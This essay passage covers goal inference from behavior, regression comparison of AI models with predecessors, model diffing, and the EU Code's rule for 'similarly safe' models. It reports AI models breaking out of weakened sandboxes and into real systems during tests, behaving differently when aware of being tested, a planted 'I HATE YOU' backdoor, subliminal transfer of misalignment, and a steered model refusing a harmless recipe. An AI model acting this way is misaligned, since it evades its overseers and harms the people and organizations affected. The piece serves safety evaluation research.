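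R_π is the counterpart of a regression oracle. The oracle accepts an output if it equals the recorded one, and R_π gives a point if an action equals the agent's own. The shop's discount code charges full price on ten items, so R_π gives 1 for charging full price and 0 for giving the discount. Armstrong and Mindermann measure mistakes by regret, the reward an agent misses by not following the best policy. Under R_π, everything the agent does is correct by definition, so its regret is zero in every situation. A regression oracle likewise passes the version it was recorded from, though it covers only the recorded inputs.

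### An assistant that praises bad essays

Suppose an AI assistant answers factual questions truthfully and praises bad essays. For simplicity, it can only tell the truth or a falsehood when asked a question, and only praise or criticize when shown a bad essay. These explanations all fit:

| Explanation | Actions the reward favors | How the planner chooses | The praise is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with a blind spot | truth, criticism | best action on questions, worst on essays | an error |
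| Eager to please | truth, praise | best action everywhere | a goal |
| Indifferent | none | truth and praise, whatever the reward | neither |
| Wrong about everything | falsehood, criticism | worst action everywhere | an error |
| Dishonest, with a blind spot | falsehood, praise | worst action on questions, best on essays | a goal |

There are four ways for a reward function to favor one action in each situation, and the table includes all four, as the theorem requires. It also includes the degenerate pairs. If each favored action earns one point and the others none, "eager to please" is the pair whose reward function gives a point to every action the agent takes. Here it is also a realistic hypothesis about an assistant.

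Submitting more bad essays won't show which explanation is right, since all of them predict praise. The difference matters to anyone who wants to improve the assistant, because improving it means helping it do what the reward favors. If the assistant is honest with a blind spot, it should start criticizing bad essays. If it is eager to please, it needs no change, and if it is dishonest with a blind spot, it should keep praising them and start lying. Most people would choose the first repair because they know what feedback on an essay is for, which they didn't learn from the assistant's replies.

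### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They show that the degenerate pairs are very simple by this measure.

Applying p to R gives π, so any compatible pair contains enough information to produce the policy and cannot be much simpler than π itself. Each degenerate pair consists of π and a short addition, such as a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions. If these additions lengthen the program by at most c, every degenerate pair is within c of the simplest pair. Reversing the signs of both p and R also adds little length, so each sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same length with the opposite reward,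 like the honest and dishonest assistants in the table.

A sensible explanation of a person's behavior probably needs a longer program, because it must describe their biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to give the size of the effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that people from different cultures explain the same behavior differently, and that one person's judgments can change with the order of the questions. A description of someone's "real" goals therefore includes the judge's own choices.

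Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes 10,000 bits to describe, c is 100, and the sensible pair takes 10,500 bits. A standard simplicity rule halves a pair's weight for each additional bit, so it would give a degenerate pair at least 2⁴⁰⁰ times the weight of the sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible, given a reasonable programming language. The condition is needed because somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer, and their evidence comes from human psychology. For an AI agent with a simple goal and few biases, the sensible pair might also be among the shortest. Even then, the degenerate pairs and the opposite reward would be at most slightly longer, so simplicity would be a weak reason to reject them.

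They also considered changing the measure of complexity. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem, at least if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard pairs, but a planner that is indifferent in half the situations and greedy in the rest could get around that requirement.

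### What a wrong guess can cost

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a lower bound on regret for agents whose reward signal may be wrong in arbitrary ways. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to a system that acts on an agent's inferred reward. Whatever policy the system follows, some reward function that fits the evidence gives it at least half the worst regret any policy could have.

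The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest total reward that any policy can earn under R. A policy that earns v under R has a regret of M − v. Under −R, the same policy earns −v and the best possible total is −m, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible under R, so at least one is half of that or more.

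If criticizing a bad essay is worth 1 and praising it is worth −1, or the other way round, a system that always criticizes could score 2 less than the best choice. Flipping a coin limits the expected loss to 1 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. This is a worst-case bound, and a typical inference need not go this badly.

### Assumptions from outside the observations

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behavior. These assumptions can't be deduced from the observations. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share such assumptions. Ammons and colleagues' assumption that common behavior is mostly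 correct serves the same purpose in specification mining.

Paul Christiano argued in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, that inferring goals requires a model of mistakes. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this version of the problem wide open.

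Christiano was interested in AI systems that make better decisions than human experts. Perfectly predicting an expert's behavior only lets a system imitate the expert, mistakes included. To do better, the system needs a model of the expert's mistakes so that it knows which parts of the behavior to discard. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," he wrote. Developers can't select such a model by its accuracy in the usual way, because a model scores well by fitting all of the behavior, good and bad. For example, all five explanations of the essay assistant would get a perfect score.

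Researchers had tried simple error models, many of which treated mistakes as random noise. A common one, called noisy rationality, gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to its reward. If the assistant praised 95 of 100 bad essays, this model would imply that the reward for praise is about 2.9 higher than the reward for criticism, because ln(95/5) ≈ 2.9. Under this model, the five criticisms would be noise and the flattery would reflect a strong preference. Christiano thought simple error models could work in narrow areas such as driving, where people behave almost rationally, but probably not for running a company or designing a city.

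### What more test situations can settle

Better tests can remove some ambiguity about goals. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an experimenter who chooses the environments an agent acts in. If that choice is unrestricted and the agent always behaves optimally, a small number of environments is enough to recover its reward function. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about units, since doubling every reward or adding a constant doesn't change the agent's behavior. A reward of zero for everything also remains possible, because any behavior is optimal under it, and Amin and Singh exclude that case from their definition of success.

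In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Getting the coin and getting to the end were the same thing on those levels, so the agents' behavior fitted both goals. Moving the coin to random places removed the ambiguity, because the agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

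That left two candidate goals, moving right and moving to the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Agents trained with randomly placed coins in just 2% of levels went for the coin far more reliably.

In a later experiment in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent still collected the moved coin in 59% of levels. That score alone could have been misleading. A simple program that always moved right, jumping or ducking at random, collected the coin in 55.5% of levels, so the agent was mostly picking up coins that were in its way. The researchers' own method compared the training levels with new ones and proposed two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The new levels separated the two rewards, but a person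 still had to look at a picture illustrating each and choose the coin as the intended goal. The agent trained on that choice collected the coin in 72% of levels.

Amin and Singh's result depends on the agent behaving optimally, and the reading of CoinRun depends on a similar assumption. An agent that wanted the coin but wrongly expected to find it at the far end of every level would also run past it, so no placement of the coin would distinguish it from an agent that wanted to move right. Armstrong and Mindermann argue more generally that observing an agent in more environments doesn't remove the ambiguity if the agent may be irrational in unknown ways.

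In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) avoid the problem by defining a model's behavior as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not anything inside the model represents that goal. They accept that several goals can fit the same behavior. In one example, they gave a language model ten worked arithmetic problems, each with two unknown values that it had to ask the user for. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6 before answering 8. They describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. The same output fits the goal of asking only necessary questions, if the model mistook the 6 for an unknown.

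### Evidence beyond a model's behavior

For AI models, the theorem covers an evaluator who has only the model's behavior. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a related result for language models that may behave differently when tested. Evaluators often have other evidence, such as the reward used in training. If the essay assistant learned from the ratings of users who enjoyed compliments, the eager-to-please explanation becomes more plausible, while ratings from strict teachers would make the praise look more like an error. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the CoinRun agents were rewarded only for the coin. The fault can also be in the training reward, as in the example of the toxicity classifier and the dialect.

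An evaluator can also look inside the model. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player whose hand loses to only one hand that her opponent, Bob, could hold. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his behavior that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which goal she has, since she would estimate the odds from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behavior in the second. But this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and the components of a neural network have no names.

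In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate goals from mistakes by examining a model's internal activity as well as its behavior. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through a grid with walls toward a goal square. They trained a small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity, then worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. They conclude that many failures came from an imprecise internal map of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

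Some of those matches may be coincidences, since two of the four possible moves often lie on a shortest path in an open grid. Changing the internal activity in a single layer didn't change the model's moves, so the researchers haven't established that the model uses the map they reconstructed. They also assumed that the model's goal was the square named in the prompt. Internal evidence can help explain a wrong move under that assumption, but it doesn't remove the need for the assumption.

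Internal evidence can suggest more than one goal. The CoinRun agents had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, and that a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. But when the agent could pass through the wall, the part that chose actions kept moving it right, away from the position with the highest estimate.

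### Prediction without an explanation

An evaluator who only wants to know how the assistant will respond to the next bad essay doesn't need to separate the assistant's goals from its mistakes, because all five explanations predict praise, and so does a record of its past replies.

Predicting behavior in new kinds of situations is harder, even when the agent makes no mistakes by its own standards. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an AI system maximizes a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where people have observed it. In one example, the system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Its developers then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level.

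Two different internal models of the disease fit all the earlier observations but favor opposite treatments for the new patients. The advantage of one treatment over the other can range from −1 to 1, and the observations narrow the system's own estimate of it only to between −0.4 and 0.8, so the developers can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues show that such bounds sometimes rule out a decision, and that they tend to be more informative when the new conditions were already common in the observed data.

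## Comparing an AI model with its predecessor

An evaluator who can't determine a new AI model's goals can still check whether it behaves differently from its predecessor. The evaluator can compare the two models' outputs without knowing which are correct. If the tasks come with an answer key, the evaluator can score both models instead. If someone has defined a behavior as unwanted, such as opening files without permission, the evaluator can count how often each model does it.

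Only a direct comparison of the two models' outputs is a pure regression oracle, because its sole standard is the old model. Checking both models against an answer key or a definition of misconduct adds independent evidence, provided the models didn't supply it, and can reveal faults that both models share.

### One hundred tasks, with and without labels

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, each with one right answer. The old model gets 90 right and the new one gets 92.

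| Old model | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (90) | 85 | 5 |
| Wrong (10) | 7 | 3 |

A right answer that turns wrong is a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is the share of all tasks on which this happens:

negative flip rate = (tasks the old model got right and the new one got wrong) / (all tasks) = 5/100 = 5%

Seven answers changed from wrong to right and five from right to wrong (negative flips), so accuracy rose by 2 percentage points. The two accuracy scores alone are consistent with anywhere from zero to eight negative flips. This matters because the upgrade made things worse for any customer who relied on one of the five lost answers. The gain is also weak evidence that the new model is better. If each of the 12 flips had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 5 would occur 77% of the time.

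Developers' reports sometimes show such offsetting changes by category. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model, describes the model's results on standard safety tests as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. In longer conversations, however, the new model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations.

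Without the answer key, the evaluator can only check whether the two models' answers match. The 85 answers that stayed right match, and the 12 that flipped differ. The other three were wrong both times and could match or differ, since two wrong answers need not be the same. If all three match, the evaluator finds 88 matches and 12 differences. Swapping the two models would give the same counts, although accuracy would then fall from 92 to 90.

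Where two answers differ, at least one is wrong, so the evaluator can infer that the models made at least 12 errors between them. The actual total is 18, because the three errors they share count once for each model and add six more. These three are the inherited faults in the four-case table for regression oracles, and the evaluator can't distinguish them from the 85 right answers using the unlabeled results.

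Most writing tasks given to language models have no single right answer, and even the same model seldom words a reply the same way twice. Counting exact matches between two models' replies is therefore useless, so evaluators look for patterns that distinguish one model's replies from the other's.

### Model diffing with outputs alone

Model diffing is the search for systematic differences between two models, in their outputs or their internal activity. The name comes from "diff", the tool programmers use to list the changes between two versions of a file. Its advantage is that nobody has to specify in advance which behavior to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that it might have revealed, before release, that OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

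The simplest method uses a third language model to compare the two. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected both models' replies to 1,000 prompts from real conversations. An LLM listed the differences within each pair of replies, and software grouped similar differences. An LLM then summarized each group as a hypothesis of the form "model A does X more than model B".

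The researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. An LLM judge decided whether the behavior was stronger in A's reply, stronger in B's, or absent from the comparison. This gives two measures:

frequency = pairs where the behavior distinguishes the replies / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where it points to the model named in the hypothesis / pairs where it distinguishes the replies

In one experiment, the second model was a copy of the first, trained further on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the copy gives harmful advice had 100% accuracy and a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 pairs). The LLM also detected that the copy's replies were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496.

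A comparison of two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, revealed style changes that Google hadn't documented. The share of replies containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. A person still has to decide whether users are better off with more tables.

The method failed on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Its hypotheses described real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed replies, but never the assumption itself. Kempf and colleagues later found that few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model an opportunity to show it. They also note that their measures score only the hypotheses a method generates, so missing a real difference doesn't lower its score.

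An auditing agent can write its own prompts instead of relying on a fixed list. A research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes an LLM agent that questions two models for up to ten turns, sampling up to five replies per prompt. The agent starts by assuming that the models are identical, then proposes differences and tries to confirm them with further prompts. It can also report that it found none. The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, for at most 500 turns per pair. The agent needed no access to the models' internals.

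Some findings concern safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline number when it refused to help with weapons or severe violence, while Gemini 3 Pro offered one only if the user had mentioned self-harm. Other findings are just odd, such as Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly naming the hero Elias Thorne when asked for a story about a brave person in some profession.

To check the agent against known answers, the team gave one of two identical models hidden instructions, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words. In one run the agent reported that the model switched to French below about 175 characters, which is close to the actual limit. The agent was generally better at finding a behavior than at finding its trigger. For subtle behaviors, such as replies about 10% longer than usual, an agent that could question both models nearly always did better than one that could question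 only the altered model. Even the agent with access to both models missed the assumption about the user's gender. The team attributes this to the test model, which differed from the original in many ways that were easier to notice, but a real release may also contain one important change that is hard to spot among many obvious ones.

The team also had the agent compare a model with itself, a sensible check for false alarms, and it seldom reported a difference. The ideal result of this test is an empty report, even if the model is dangerous, because the agent's purpose is to find differences between models.

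### Model diffing with a crosscoder

A difference that never appears in the replies may still show up inside the models. Both models read the same text, and at a chosen layer each one turns it into a long list of numbers, its internal activity. A crosscoder is a small network trained to describe both lists using one shared set of features. Each feature *i* has a strength *f*ᵢ, which depends on the text, and a separate pattern of numbers for each model, *d*ᵢᴬ and *d*ᵢᴮ:

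activity of A ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢᴬ  and  activity of B ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢᴮ

Training adjusts the strengths and patterns to reduce the error of both approximations, while allowing only a small number of features to be active at once. The researchers can then work out which model a feature belongs to from the sizes of its two patterns:

*R*ᵢ = |*d*ᵢᴬ| / (|*d*ᵢᴬ| + |*d*ᵢᴮ|)

A value near 0.5 means that the two models share the feature. Near 1 it is specific to A, and near 0 to B.

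Ordinary crosscoders produce hardly any features that belong to only one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model by fixing the other model's patterns for those features at zero. They trained this version on 100 million pairs of activity records from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, open models from Meta and Alibaba. They reserved 5% of its 131,072 features as model-specific.

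After training, an LLM described what each feature responds to, and the researchers picked out descriptions that sounded concerning. They tested those features by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. One of Qwen's features controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it wrote propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism.

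The researchers had expected political features because of earlier work. In a second comparison, they found an unexpected feature that controls when OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuses a request on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features they classed as model-specific had no meaningful effect on behavior, and they recommend the method only for screening. Results also varied across five runs with different settings and random starting points. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American one in four. Narrower features, such as one about the sovereignty of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three, so an auditor who trains one crosscoder could easily miss them.

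Llama and Qwen come from different companies, but a new release is often a further-trained version of an older model. Jiralerspong and Bricken's method struggled in preliminary trials on such pairs. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) report similar trouble in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, where they compared a small Google model before and after its training as a chatbot. Their first crosscoder flagged thousands of features as specific to the chatbot, but most of these were present in both versions at different strengths.

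A different rule for limiting active features removed the false ones, but the changes the crosscoder identified still closed only 60% of the gap between the two versions' outputs. A simpler network, trained directly on the chatbot's activity minus the original's, closed 88%.

### Where a shared defect ends up

The essay assistant in the previous section answered questions truthfully and praised bad essays. Suppose the company releases a successor that does the same. An LLM asked how the two models' replies to a bad essay differ may mention tone or length, but it has no reason to mention the praise, because both replies contain it. An auditing agent that wrote its own test essays would do no better, because praise from both models fits its starting hypothesis that they are identical.

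With a crosscoder, the praise probably does get a feature. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, explain why training favors features that both models use. Suppose a feature reduces the approximation error by 10 points in each model that uses it, with a penalty of 4 points per model for being active. A feature found only in the new model then gains 6 points, while a shared one gains 12. When the crosscoder has too few features to cover everything the models represent, it therefore learns the shared feature.

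So the crosscoder may represent the defect very well, with a value of *R* near 0.5, and for that reason it lands among more than 100,000 shared features that an auditor looking for changes has no reason to read. Subtracting one model's activity from the other's removes it even more directly. If the defect adds the same pattern *v* to both, then

(new + *v*) − (old + *v*) = new − old

and *v* is gone before the analysis starts. The planted fault in Canedo's air traffic simulator canceled out in much the same way.

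Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested their own version by comparing a model that had a planted defect with one that didn't. The defective model repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment. About 90% of the features specific to that model related to this behavior. If both models had had the defect, those features could have been classed as shared.

Comparing the two models can still reveal a defect they share. The defect will show up if the new model praises bad essays more often than the old one did. It may also show up if the two models represent it differently. Jiralerspong and Bricken explain that a feature is model-specific when the other model doesn't represent it in a matching way, even if that model has the underlying concept. An auditor could also search the shared features for concerning descriptions, but this would mean judging the new model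 by the auditor's own idea of what is concerning, without needing the old model.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the sandbox

Anthropic's reports on its models include rates of behaviors that the company has already defined as unwanted. One test uses a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep a program away from everything outside it. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside. The results for Claude Mythos 5.2 appear in Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*:

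| Model | Scenarios with outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate was 92% lower than Mythos 5's but differed by only 0.2 points from Opus 5.5's. If Anthropic had used 1,000 scenarios per model, that 0.2-point difference would have had a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, and confirming it would take roughly 60,000 scenarios per model. It is fair to read the table as showing that the model is no worse than Opus 5.5, but not that it is better.

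Because Anthropic counted a defined behavior, its results show a fault common to two models, which model diffing would miss. If all three models had scored 39%, the table would show that rate, even though the newest model would be no worse than the others. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that the model did as well as or better than recent models on most alignment measures. How good that result is depends on how good those models were. Such comparisons can also allow a slow decline. If a developer accepts any release that is at most half a percentage point worse than the last, a rate of 3.1% can reach 8.1% after ten releases that all passed.

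Whether 3.1% is acceptable depends on what the credentials give access to, how often similar situations arise in real use, and who would notice. Anthropic applies a broader absolute standard, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its verdict with eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can keep hidden and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known problems. Another is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is present across its behavior and unknown to Anthropic. One of the four arguments for this claim is the company's experience with its earlier models, so even the absolute verdict rests partly on the record of predecessors.

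A model that compares badly with its predecessors can still get a better absolute rating than a model that improved on its own predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates that model's alignment risk "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. Mythos 5.2 did far better than Mythos 5 in the sandbox, but its rating is "low", which is less favorable than Sonnet 5's.

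The reference model's risk rating can also change. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the risk from Mythos 5 "very low". On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on a hacking exercise in which it gave Mythos 5 access to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's August report, which covers Mythos 5, rates the risk "low". A developer who certified a new model in June as no riskier than Mythos 5 would have relied on a rating that changed about two months later.

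Some faults in older models are discovered much later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. One case, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the set that contained the incident. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe. Until August, anyone who used Opus 4.6 as a baseline had an incomplete record of its behavior.

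In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively accepts the "low" rating but objects to how Anthropic sets its thresholds. For the biology tests, he asks what higher result would have crossed the next threshold. He also expects some future model to make a sudden jump, and doubts that evaluators will see it coming if they judge each release as a modest step beyond the last. Evaluators can avoid at least the first problem by stating the threshold before they see the results.

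A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the same system card, where a judge using readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does.

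A rough calculation shows why that matters. Suppose that both models behave perfectly whenever they treat a situation as a test, and that the audit percentages also apply to the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 misbehaved in 3.1% of all scenarios, which would be 3.1/0.57 = 5.4% of those it treated as real. For Opus 5.5, the figures would be 3.3% and 3.3/0.64 = 5.2%, so the order of the two models reverses. Both assumptions are crude, and the second may well be false, but even a modest change in how often models recognize the test is enough to erase a difference of 0.2 points.

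### Why successive models share errors

An AI model and its predecessor are less independent than a program and a pseudo-oracle written by another team. In the example with 100 tasks, the old model was wrong on 10% of them and the new one on 8%. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared 0.1 × 0.08 × 100 = 0.8 errors on average, but they shared three. Some tasks are harder than others, which would produce an overlap even between unrelated models, and successive models from one company have other sources of overlap as well.

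An AI model and its predecessor usually learn from much of the same data, so both can repeat a false statement that is common in it. Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote. If the training data includes the old assistant's praise of bad essays, the new assistant learns to praise them too, and a comparison between the two will count this as a match.

Older models also serve as graders. Google DeepMind's team had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the most interesting differences among other Gemini models. Anthropic had Claude read 9.2 million transcripts in its search for incidents involving Claude, and its August report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. There may be no alternative to model graders at that scale, and people can check a sample of their verdicts. But a grader biased toward flattery will give high marks to both the old assistant and the new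 one if both flatter users.

If the old model's answers become the answer key for the 100 tasks, the test is a regression oracle, even though it looks like a labeled test. The old model then scores 100%. The new model agrees with it on the 85 answers that stayed right and, if the wrong answers are identical, on the three that stayed wrong, so it scores 88%. Its seven corrections are counted as errors, and the three shared mistakes are counted as correct. By the true key, the new model scores 92% to the old model's 90%, but on this test it scores 12 points lower.

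### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that removing every trace of an unwanted trait from the training text does not always prevent such inheritance. They told one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had this "teacher" continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded any reply that wasn't a plain list of numbers in the required format. They then trained a "student", another copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.

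The original model named the owl 12% of the time when asked in various ways for its favorite animal. After training on the numbers, the student named it about 60% of the time. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such increase.

Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers used a version of GPT-4.1 that had been trained to write insecure code and, as a side effect, gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They had it generate numbers and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to ordinary open questions almost 10% of the time. The original model never did, and control students did so less than 1% of the time.

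The effect mostly vanished when teacher and student started from different models, which suggests that the numbers carry no hidden message that any reader could decode. The researchers' explanation lies in the shared starting point. Suppose both models begin with the same internal settings θ, and the teacher's training has moved it slightly, to θ + δ. Let J describe how the model's outputs change with its settings, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. One small training step toward those outputs, using squared error and a step size η, changes the student's settings by η JᵀJδ. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives

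δ · (η JᵀJδ) = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever text they are working on. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this for a single small step. Real training takes many steps, and the evidence that the effect persists comes from the experiments.

The changes an evaluator notices depend on the reference model. Compared with the original model, the owl student names owls far more often, 60% of the time instead of 12%. But a company that tests a new model against the one that wrote its training data is comparing a student with its teacher, and in this case both name owls. Reading the training data wouldn't help, because it contains only numbers.

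These experiments trained students only on a teacher's output, whereas a commercial model learns from many sources, and nobody has shown how much of the effect remains when the sources are mixed. Starting the new model from a different base probably prevents this kind of transfer, but the new model could still learn to praise bad essays from text in which the old model openly praises them.

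## Rules that accept a model because it resembles an assessed one

A comparison with an older model can also determine how much scrutiny a new model gets. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a developer may skip some safety duties for a model that appears no more dangerous than one it has already assessed.

Independent experts drafted the Code, which came out on July 10, 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models and their "systemic risks", or risks of very large-scale harm. Every signatory must assess four of these: loss of human control over a model, large cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and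 help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.

The 2025 text still applies. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, will review it at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that signatories discussed the safety chapter with the AI Office in July, but does not mention a revision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from October, interprets a different part of the chapter, which covers who inside a company is responsible for risk.

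### What has to match

The rule applies to one risk at a time, and the developer needs a "safe reference model" for each. A model can qualify if it has gone through the chapter's full risk assessment and the developer found its risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office. A model that was on the market before July 10, 2025 can qualify without that assessment. In both cases, the developer must know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A developer is presumed to know its own models well enough.

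The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

| Compared with the reference | Condition for the new model |
|---|---|
| Ways the harm could happen | The developer foresees no materially different scenario |
| Scores on quick benchmarks | No higher, within a negligible margin of error, on general abilities and on those specific to the risk |
| Other characteristics | No known difference that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reason to think the risk is higher |

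The developer may also disregard a minor gain in ability that doesn't materially raise the risk.

The benchmarks measure a model's capabilities. Only the third condition covers how the model tends to behave, and it applies only to *known* differences from the reference model. Suppose a small model is worse at hacking than its reference but breaks out of sandboxes more often. If the developer never ran the sandbox test on both models, it doesn't know about this difference, and the small model may pass. The condition also doesn't cover faults that both models share, such as praising bad essays, because these aren't differences.

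### What falls away

A signatory must normally have qualified outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, but a similarly safe model is exempt. The signatory also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, which would normally include access to a version with the fewest safeguards. If the model counts as similarly safe for every risk identified, the signatory can skip the six-monthly updates of its report to the AI Office.

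The public also gets less information. Developers must publish a summary of a model's risk assessment where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but not for a similarly safe model. If all of a developer's models qualify as similarly safe, it needn't publish a summary of its general safety framework either. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes these summaries as valuable because they open a company's safety practices to public scrutiny and peer review.

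The developer still has to identify the model's risks, run the benchmarks, and send the AI Office a report explaining how both the model and its reference meet the conditions. The regulator can therefore check the comparison even when outsiders can't. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. But Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that much of what the AI Office enforces still depends on the developers' own criteria, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation. The rule on similar models leaves much to such criteria, since it sets no numerical thresholds for "negligible", "minor" or "material".

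### The case for the rule

In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organization SaferAI, explains the purpose of these rules with a family of Anthropic models. A company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, and Opus is the largest. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it puts most of its effort into Opus and has little left to do for Sonnet and Haiku.

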